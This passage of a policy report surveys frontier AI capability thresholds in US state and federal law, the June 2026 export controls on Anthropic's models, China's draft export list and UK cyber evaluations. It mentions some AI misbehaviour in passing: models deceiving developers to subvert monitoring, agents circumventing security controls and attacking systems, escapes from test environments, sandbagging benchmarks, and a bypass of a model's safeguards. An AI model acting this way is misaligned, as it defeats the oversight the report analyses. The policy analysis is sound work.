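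The best case for a duty to report rests on the remaining clause, which requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". The lawyer Goli Mahdavi, quoted in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), described hundreds of agents that coordinated, circumvented security controls and compromised another company's systems. But circumventing a control does not always involve deception, and OpenAI could argue that an attack on one website did not demonstrate a greater risk of mass casualties. The clause also excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it, though this exclusion would not help OpenAI if the test was meant to measure hacking skill.

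SB 53 ties the reporting duty to harm, but reports are mainly useful for warning of abilities that have not yet caused harm. If a model escapes from a test environment and damages nothing, the escape is good evidence of what the next model might do, yet the developer may not have to report it.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The final version drops the cost test and adopts California's definition of a covered model. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that New York also copied California's framework requirements and its definition of catastrophic risk. A company can therefore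 write one set of capability thresholds for both states.

New York's law differs more in who administers it. Pozza, Scott and White note that the law gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. If that authority extends to the content of frameworks, the office could require more precise thresholds without a new statute, which no one in California can do under SB 53.

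Illinois went further in checking what companies do. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 7 July 2026 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, who must keep each audit report for the life of the model plus five years. Large developers must also file a statement with a state agency and pay a fee before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois (DLA Piper, 2026). This resembles registration more than licensing, since nothing suggests that the agency judges what the model can do.

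| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What puts a model in the class | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Who writes the capability thresholds | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers |
| Mandatory outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
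| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with framework and audit duties from January 2028 |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard, because developers of advanced models operate across the country. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that the laws apply to any developer whose models people in these states can use, which includes nearly every major frontier developer worldwide.

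### AB 1: a lower line and outside evaluators

On 7 December 2026, the first day of California's new session, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act. It would rewrite much of SB 53 and lower the threshold for a frontier model from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations, the figure the EU uses. If training efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, a tenfold reduction offsets about two and a half years of progress. SB 53 became law 14 months before AB 1 was introduced, so on that assumption the new threshold would at first cover slightly less capable models than the old one originally did, but that advantage would be gone by about 2028.

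AB 1 would also stop using revenue to define large developers and would apply its strongest duties to frontier developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. A well-funded company with no customers, which is exempt from the framework duty under SB 53, would have to meet the same requirements as its established rivals.

*RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a clause-by-clause reading of the December bills, discusses "dangerous capability" as a separate term in AB 1, so the bill brings back a term that SB 53's drafters had removed. The bill's catastrophic risks also include recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of building better AI systems, possibly at rapidly increasing speed. Every item on SB 53's list involves a model doing something that directly hurts people or escaping control, but self-improvement need not harm anyone when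 it happens. Including it would make companies look for an ability that matters mainly because of the abilities likely to follow it.

The duties in AB 1 respond to several weaknesses of SB 53:

- Developers would have to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally as well as before releasing them.
- The state would assign evaluators to work inside large developers, where they could see whether a company applies its thresholds honestly.
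- The definition of a reportable incident would expand to cover the loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026. Developers would have 24 hours to report an incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk.
- California's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, including, as Newsweek reports, orders to suspend a model's training, use or release.

The last power would expand what the state can do when a model crosses a capability threshold. Under SB 53, the state can punish a company for violating its own framework, but it cannot stop a company whose framework is weak if the company follows it. Under AB 1, officials who learned of an alarming ability from an evaluator could act on it regardless of what was in the company's framework.

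The sponsors of Bauer-Kahan's bill include the advocacy groups Secure AI Project and Encode AI, and the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta. Mowshowitz strongly endorses the bill but expects the legislature to fix some technical problems. He reports that several OpenAI employees have spoken in favour of it.

### SB 27: capability as a speed limit

State Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would go further than the laws discussed so far, which use a threshold to decide which models or companies have duties. It would let the state limit how quickly capabilities grow, and possibly how far. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Office of Emergency Services could use this power from July 2027. Mowshowitz reads the bill as allowing "absolute limits on capability advancement", with the government deciding how those limits change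 over time.

Such a limit needs a way to measure capability. An official capping each developer's progress per quarter would have to choose tests, decide how to combine them and respond when companies found ways to make their models score below their actual ability. Developers normally want high scores, but the limit would give them a reason to hide progress. These problems probably explain why the bill's other two mechanisms, which would start on 1 April 2027, restrict research effort rather than results.

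One of them is a cap on the share of its computing power that a "very large" developer may spend on frontier research, including training runs, experiments and AI agents that do research. The other is a waiting period after a developer last changes a frontier model's weights. During that period, the developer could sell access to the model, test it and use it for safety work, but could not use it to automate frontier research. The waiting period is meant to keep the newest model from immediately helping to build its successor. The bill leaves the size of the cap and the length of the waiting period blank.

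A very large developer is one that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier research over 12 months and has trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations. Each month it would have to publish how it divided its computing power, what its models can do, and surveys of how much the models help its employees.

Lifland and colleagues support SB 27, and some of them have advised one of its sponsors. Their main criticism is that the waiting period and the cap apply only to models above 10²⁵ operations, so a company could do its research with a smaller model. That model would only have to be better than the older large models whose waiting period had ended, not as good as the company's best. Lifland and colleagues think algorithmic progress is probably fast enough for that.

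This claim assumes very fast progress. If the waiting period is six months and the old model used 10²⁶ operations, training efficiency would have to rise tenfold in that time, or a hundredfold a year, for a new model just under 10²⁵ to overtake it through efficiency alone. The estimates in the earlier table ranged from twofold to fourfold. If the old model had used only 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a ninefold yearly gain would be enough. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to outperform human AI researchers some time in 2027, which could speed up progress enough to make their scenario realistic. Even if they are too pessimistic, the exemption is hard to defend, because the bill is meant to slow AI-driven research and should cover a small model that does such research well. They recommend removing or revising the exemption. For instance, the waiting period could apply to every model that a very large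 developer uses for frontier research, which would make the 10²⁵ line unnecessary for that purpose.

Lifland and colleagues raise several other problems. Independent checks of the monthly reports would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Developers could choose how to count their operations and so lower their reported research share. They could also let start-ups do the research with their newest models, then find ways to bring the results back. Lifland and colleagues still think the bill might, "quite optimistically", provide about a year of extra time.

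### What puts a model in the federal class

Both federal proposals rely on compute. The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Any company that starts training one is a frontier developer. Two higher tiers depend on a company's revenue and its spending on AI development over the previous 36 months. A large developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending, and a very large developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

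The discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which the same two representatives released before the FRONTIER Act, uses the same 10²⁶ figure. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it also counts a company as a frontier developer only if its gross revenue exceeds $50 million. A heavily funded laboratory with no sales could therefore train the world's most capable model and have no obligations under the draft's frontier provisions. The FRONTIER Act would at least require the laboratory to report on the model and disclose incidents.

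A new official at the Department of Commerce could change the FRONTIER Act's thresholds, but only by raising them. The bill requires this official to choose the level that best captures models posing catastrophic risk, taking into account improvements in algorithms and hardware. Those improvements are mostly reasons to lower the compute threshold. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability 2.5-fold each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 1.6 × 10²⁵ by the first of the two-yearly reviews. The official could not lower the threshold to cover a model trained with that much compute, but could raise it to exempt developers of large but harmless models.

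The bill described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) would keep states from filling the gap. Its preemption clause bars them from imposing their own duties on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and the summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. AB 1's lower threshold would probably be preempted too. The Great American AI Act draft would preempt, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate model development.

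The FRONTIER Act would improve on SB 53 in other respects. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes help with cyber weapons, even when a person directs the attack. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the Act's four types of critical safety incident require no harm. One of the three is loss of control of a frontier model, which would make the Hugging Face attack much easier to classify as reportable. Congress has passed neither proposal, and any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

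### Should companies write the thresholds?

The best argument for SB 53's approach is that it lets governments learn from companies. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies hold much of the relevant expertise, and that governments may entrench rules that do not work if they legislate before they have good evidence, but may leave the public exposed if they wait for it. Letting companies design their own risk practices, and making them disclose the results, produces evidence for better rules later. A company that discovers an unexpected ability during testing can also write a threshold for it within days, while an agency might need two years of notice and comment.

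The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The three thresholds from 2025 give this view some support. A legislature that had tried to specify dangerous abilities in 2023 might well have included chemical weapons and missed the automation of AI research, which now dominates the debate in Sacramento.

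Disclosure produces useful evidence only if someone can check it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes the law because enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. Outside audits and embedded evaluators would largely meet this objection, but they would not fix a threshold that is too lenient, because a developer can comply fully with a weak framework. SB 53's findings call for "standardized, and objective reporting", but the law sets no minimum for how strict a threshold must be or how precisely a company must state it.

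A proposed California ballot initiative, *AI Worker Protection*, would leave the definition of a "Frontier Capability Threshold" entirely to a public commission, which would set it by regulation using objective and measurable criteria. This could be difficult, because the commission would have to identify systems that pose a material risk of physical harm, mass job losses, threats to democratic integrity or dangerous concentrations of power. Job losses depend heavily on what employers do with a model, so it is doubtful that any capability test could predict them.

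The FRONTIER Act would divide responsibility more practically. Companies would still write their own thresholds, but the Department of Commerce would set minimum requirements for the frameworks and review them every year. Very large developers would also need a licensed outside organisation to judge whether their safeguards are adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Applying that test would again involve all the difficulties of estimating risk, but it would at least allow an assessor to reject a framework that the company had fully followed.

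Minimum requirements make the most sense for dangers that people already understand. By 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a threshold for help with biological weapons, so a regulator could compare the three and require every large developer to meet the strictest workable one. When only a company's own researchers have seen an ability, the company will have to write the first threshold, and the state's main task is to make sure it is told about those abilities.

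## National security controls in the United States and China

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gives the federal government its own capability threshold. State laws leave companies to decide which abilities are dangerous, but under this order the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American signals intelligence agency, decides when a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks is dangerous. The threshold is secret, and developers take part voluntarily. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used a different law to restrict two of Anthropic's models, and the company withdrew both worldwide.

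### How a model becomes a covered frontier model

Section 3 of the order, as filed with the Federal Register, gave the NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.

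The order's only criterion is cyber capability. It does not mention training compute, revenue or numbers of users. A start-up's small model could therefore qualify if it was trained to break into networks, while a far larger model that could help design a dangerous pathogen but was poor at hacking would not.

Under the voluntary framework that section 3 of the order calls for, a company about to finish a new model can ask the government whether the model is covered. If it is, the company can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the company and the government can choose together. (An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days.) The order sets no length for the partner stage, so the public could wait much longer than a month for the model.

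The class is also meant to help defenders. Section 2 directs CISA to make it easier for public agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

Section 3 of the order ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement by this order, because a statute must authorise a mandatory licence and the order invokes none. The order also gives private parties no rights they can enforce against the government, so a developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model cannot sue under the order alone.

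### The unpublished framework

Officials met their 1 August deadline for the AI framework, but the White House has not published it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the framework is unclassified but the benchmarks and thresholds are classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. Open-source developers largely did not see it, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), and a coalition of the left and right wants the White House to publish the document. In mid-October, Conner's list of open questions included which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

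Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) describes one known provision, which says that nothing in the framework should be interpreted as restricting open models once developers have released them. This concedes little in practice, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. But it means the government can influence an open model only before release, and only if the developer chooses to involve it.

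In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026), Conner argues that the framework amounts to compulsory licensing. The June directive against Anthropic showed other developers what could happen to a company that resisted a request. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it shared the list of partners with officials. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch. No law required OpenAI to get permission, but it waited 12 days to release the finished product broadly.

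A licensing system normally has a rule against releasing a product without permission, an official who can refuse permission, and a penalty for releasing it anyway. The framework has no such rule, but the Commerce Department can send an export letter to a company of its choosing, which gives an official the power to refuse and creates a penalty for going ahead. A company that has seen this happen to a rival may act as if the rule existed too. The argument is therefore persuasive for large American developers, but weaker for a company that does not care about being in Washington's "good graces", as a source put it to Axios.

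The directive did not breach the order, although the Center for American Progress also calls it a "stark contradiction" of the order's disclaimer. The disclaimer limits only what section 3 authorises, section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers, and the Commerce Department relied on a 2018 statute. The directive did, however, make the promise of a voluntary system much less believable.

Favouritism is a more serious worry. The Center for American Progress points out that, without public rules, an administration could secretly approve early access to a powerful model for its own party's national committee and deny it to the other party's. The think tank accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but it wants Congress to grant that power for limited periods, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

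### What secrecy does to a legal line

If the NSA published its benchmark tasks, attackers could learn which techniques it fears most, and a developer could train a model to fail those tasks while keeping its other skills. These are good reasons to keep the tests secret, but they apply less well to the capability threshold. The government could, for example, announce that a model is covered when it can break into a well-defended company network without human help, and keep the test networks secret. Executive Order 14110 publicly described dangerous tasks in much this way.

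Under Executive Order 14409, even the definition of the covered class of models is secret. By contrast, the IRS does not reveal the formula it uses to select tax returns for audit, but the tax code is public, so people can work out what they owe. Anthropic or OpenAI can find out whether the order covers a model by calling officials they already work with, while a start-up that adapts an open model for security testing may not know whom to ask or whether it needs to.

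Secrecy would matter little if the framework were voluntary in practice, because a company that misjudged the threshold would not be breaking the law. The objection to secrecy grows stronger as companies face more pressure to take part. Schauer argued for rules on the grounds that they restrain the officials who apply them, but nobody outside the government can check whether a classified threshold was the same for two rival companies, or whether the NSA keeps it at a fixed level of danger or raises it as models improve.

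Commentators have had to supply their own definitions of covered models. The Center for American Progress describes them as general-purpose models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones, although section 3 concerns only cyber capabilities. A specialised hacking model would be covered on a reading based on section 3 but not under the Center's definition.

The NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch its mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on funding from the developers they would assess. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, a term the order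 does not define. These changes would make errors and favouritism less likely while keeping the tests secret.

### Eighteen days in June

The dispute that made the framework look compulsory began with a product launch. Since April, Anthropic had offered its Claude Mythos Preview model only to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies, through a programme called Project Glasswing. It considered models of this class so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that they had "reached a threshold where they present significant risks".

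On 9 June, Anthropic released two successors built on the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public. Its classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests, passed most questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners with the cyber safeguards lifted.

Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding with White House officials and then with the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Fortune (2026) reports that Jassy was also worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models.

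At 5:21 pm the next day, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, News Times, 2026, reprinted from Bloomberg). The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to pull its newest model (*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026).

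Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Although the order applied only to foreigners, American customers also lost access, as did defenders who were using Mythos 5 to secure software. A company that had verified its customers' nationality might have been able to keep serving Americans.

The government lifted the restriction in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to partners named in an annex and to their foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Anthropic's own foreign staff could use it too. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, still required a licence. A letter of 30 June ended the licence requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on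 Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Fable 5 went back on general sale the next day.

It is less clear what Anthropic had to do in return. In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick noted that the company had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models, but he did not elaborate (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He later wrote on X that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

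The company gives more detail in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, at the cost of stopping more harmless coding requests. It also made four commitments:

- Government testers will get earlier access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
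- Anthropic will notify officials quickly about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry.

Anthropic presents these as commitments, partly based on earlier cooperation, and does not identify any as a legal condition. It also continued to coordinate with the government on who else could use Mythos 5, though it no longer needed a licence to supply the model to anyone.

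### Two accounts of the same bypass

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the government's account on X the day after the directive. He said a trusted partner had found a way through the safeguards that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos 5. By his account, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. According to Tom's Hardware, the administration then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the flaw. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official spoke to Lawrence (2026) of the company's "recklessness".

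Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the bypass was narrow and exposed a few minor, already known flaws. It adds that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any bypass. The company had warned at launch that perfect safeguards were probably impossible, and it argued that recalling a model over one narrow failure would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government treated every developer this way. It wanted officials to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

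Both sides agree that someone got past a safeguard, but they disagree about what the bypass exposed. The public evidence favours Anthropic on this point, but nearly all of it comes from Anthropic. After two weeks of review, the company reported that several weaker models could reproduce the results. It also said that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extremely strong. The government has published no technical findings. According to Nolan, Semafor's unnamed sources said officials suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass, but Semafor could not establish what evidence they had. Anthropic said that the White House never raised Chinese access with it.

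The accounts of the procedure are easier to reconcile. White House officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate, while the source close to the company told Nolan that Anthropic had no earlier warning of a national security threat. Both could be true if the calls dealt with the bypass and officials never explained why they considered it so dangerous.

Four members of Congress from both parties wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask what standard the department had applied, whether it had tested other models against the same standard, and what would persuade it to lift the requirement (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026). They also asked when officials had first raised their concerns and whether the company had had a chance to respond to the facts.

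### Which law the government used

Lutnick's directive used the Commerce Department's rules for "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The common claim that it put the models under the arms-traffic rules, or in the same legal regime as weapons-grade uranium, is wrong. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which cover weapons and other military items, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses exports of enriched uranium under the Atomic Energy Act.

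According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two powers. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the Commerce Department inform a company that it needs a licence because an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries. A letter issued under the second power, called an "is informed" letter, takes effect immediately, without public rulemaking. The department has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

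Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. Lutnick gave no facts to support this. Mayer Brown considers the concern plausible, given the models' reported abilities, but finds no precedent for turning a rule about particular countries into a licence requirement for all foreigners worldwide.

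A harder legal question is whether Anthropic exports anything when a person in Toronto types a question into Fable 5. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country. But a user of Fable 5 receives only an answer, not the model's weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the model. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked that power.

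The department could reply that access sometimes does transfer the technology. A foreign laboratory can distil a model using only its answers, and Anthropic has often complained of this. The Harvard essay counters that the deemed-export rule doesn't cover the machine-readable version of a program, even though programmers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers another theory, that some individual answers count as controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Instructions for a cyberattack might qualify, which could justify controlling such answers. But to justify blocking every foreign user, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed.

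The directive's legal basis was therefore strongest for foreign employees who could handle the weights and weakest for ordinary customers, the great majority of those it cut off. One customer, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June. The government lifted the requirement a week later, so the courts may never have to decide whether it was lawful.

### Weights, product or safeguard

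Lutnick's letter restricted "the Mythos or Fable models", but "model" can mean several things. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had the same weights but different safeguards and customers. The government's actions do not fully fit any single interpretation of what it had classified.

| Possible object of the control | What this reading explains | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Why the control covered both models | Why customers who never receive the weights lost access, and why a new classifier helped to end the control |
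| The product, meaning a model as a company offers it to particular users | Why Mythos 5 could return to named partners while Fable 5 could not return to the public | Why the control covered Mythos 5 at all, when only vetted partners had it |
| The failed safeguard | Why the government acted three days after the launch, and why it relented after a repair | Why the control covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic supplied without its cyber safeguards |

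The Biden administration added the weights of advanced models to the export control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Mayer Brown observes that the June letter seems to be the first to treat a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

Sacks's account suggests that the controls depended on the safeguard, but the order in which the models came back suggests that they depended on a combination of ability and audience. On 26 June the government released the version with fewer safeguards to organisations it trusted and kept the better-protected version from the public. That is a sensible way to manage risk, but it made the legal status of one set of weights depend on who was using them and through which filter.

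Whether the law classified the weights, the product or the failed safeguard affects what else it covers. If it had classified the weights, anything else Anthropic built on them would have needed a licence too, even a recipe translator. If it had classified the product, the company could have offered the same weights under a new name and argued that the letter did not apply. If it had classified the failed safeguard, every developer would be exposed to the same control, since users eventually find ways around all current safeguards.

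### Was it a capability threshold?

An administration official described the decision as a capability threshold. The official told Axios that the government did not see the same danger in other models because they did not exceed the level Mythos had reached, and that any future model that crossed it would have to go through the government before release (reported by Nolan).

On that reading, the government had a consistent reason to leave GPT-5.5 alone. A capability threshold applies to the most a model can do, even if one bypass exposes only a small part of it. Anthropic showed that GPT-5.5 could match what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5. That is good evidence that the bypass revealed little, but not that GPT-5.5 was as capable as Mythos 5, which Anthropic advertised as having the strongest cyber skills of any model.

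Mythos Preview is a better test case. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as "comparable to, or somewhat stronger than" this earlier model in most cases, and only vetted partners could use either one. A threshold set near the ability of Mythos 5 should probably have covered Mythos Preview too, but Anthropic interpreted the directive as not affecting any of its other models.

The timing also counts against the official's description. The NSA's benchmarks were not due until August, and nobody had announced a level before Anthropic launched the models. By the time the control ended, a classifier and the company's relationship with the government had changed, but the models' abilities had not, as far as anyone has reported. Officials seem to have been watching these models because of their capability, but to have acted because a safeguard reportedly failed. That makes the control closer to a risk threshold,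 though the government never stated how much risk it would accept.

Politics may have played a part in the June directive. Earlier that year, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused contract terms allowing its models to be used for "all lawful purposes". Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the directive, Rozenshtein reports, although Sacks denied any connection to the dispute. The delay to GPT-5.6 two weeks later, which officials requested but did not order, is some evidence that they were applying the same idea to Anthropic's main competitor.

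A published threshold would have made these explanations easier to tell apart, because outsiders could have checked GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview against it. Mayer Brown describes a way to publish one under export law. Once the department has identified the technical parameters that concern it, it could list them in a temporary category for newly controlled items. Every developer would then know which models need a licence.

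### China's draft export list

On 16 October 2026, China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of these technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

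Unlike Lutnick's letter, the draft does not restrict remote access. It covers a company that deploys a restricted model overseas, but not one that lets foreigners use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. Under a rule like that, Anthropic's foreign customers could have kept using Fable 5 on American servers.

Models, agents and computing clusters are kinds of technology, not levels of ability. The list's effect would depend on whether its entries also specify a performance level. A hypothetical entry for "agents that find software flaws" would cover both a student's weak prototype and the best system in the country. Requiring a minimum success rate on a set of test programs would exclude the prototype, but someone would have to run the test. The commerce ministry's assurance that most AI technology will stay freely exportable suggests narrow entries, though an entry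 can be narrow because it names a particular technique, without setting a performance level.

The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, so a model's ability alone does not determine whether it is controlled. If two companies had equally capable models of a listed kind and one had already published its weights, only the other would need a licence to deploy its model abroad.

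## Testing whether a model has crossed the line

A capability threshold has no effect until someone finds that a model has reached it. Suppose a law covers any model that can break into a well-defended company network without human help. To apply it, testers have to choose tasks that represent such a break-in, draw out the model's full ability (called elicitation), score its attempts and allow for chance. A regulator or the company then has to decide whether the result is good enough to act on. An error at any of these steps can cause the model to be misclassified.

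The NSA's benchmarks are classified, so the best public example comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

### A 32-step attack on a company network

Many cyber tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. As AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains, even the hardest of these test one skill at a time, while a real attacker has to link dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it.

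The testers gave each model access to the network, told it to attack, and let the strongest models use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. (Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.) Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to vetted partners, was the first model to take over the whole network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which succeeded in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

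The exercise is easier than the attack in the example law because the model starts inside the network, nobody defends the network, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself. It cannot say whether the model could attack well-defended ones, and even ten successes in ten attempts would not have shown that.

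*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests probably now need active defenders, because simpler settings are no longer hard enough for current models. Such tests are much more expensive to build, and their results depend on the defenders' skill. The same model might beat a small firm's part-time administrator and lose to a bank's security team, so a law that uses the term "well-defended" would also have to specify how well.

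Results can also mislead when a task requires several skills. The first version of Mythos Preview failed AISI's other network exercise, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on industrial control systems. But it got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. The newer version completed the exercise in 3 of 10 attempts.

### When models outgrow a test

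A test saturates when the best models score close to the maximum. The newsletter Understanding AI describes how this happened to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%.

Cyber tests have saturated faster. No model could complete AISI's expert-level challenges before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said the company's AI agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026).

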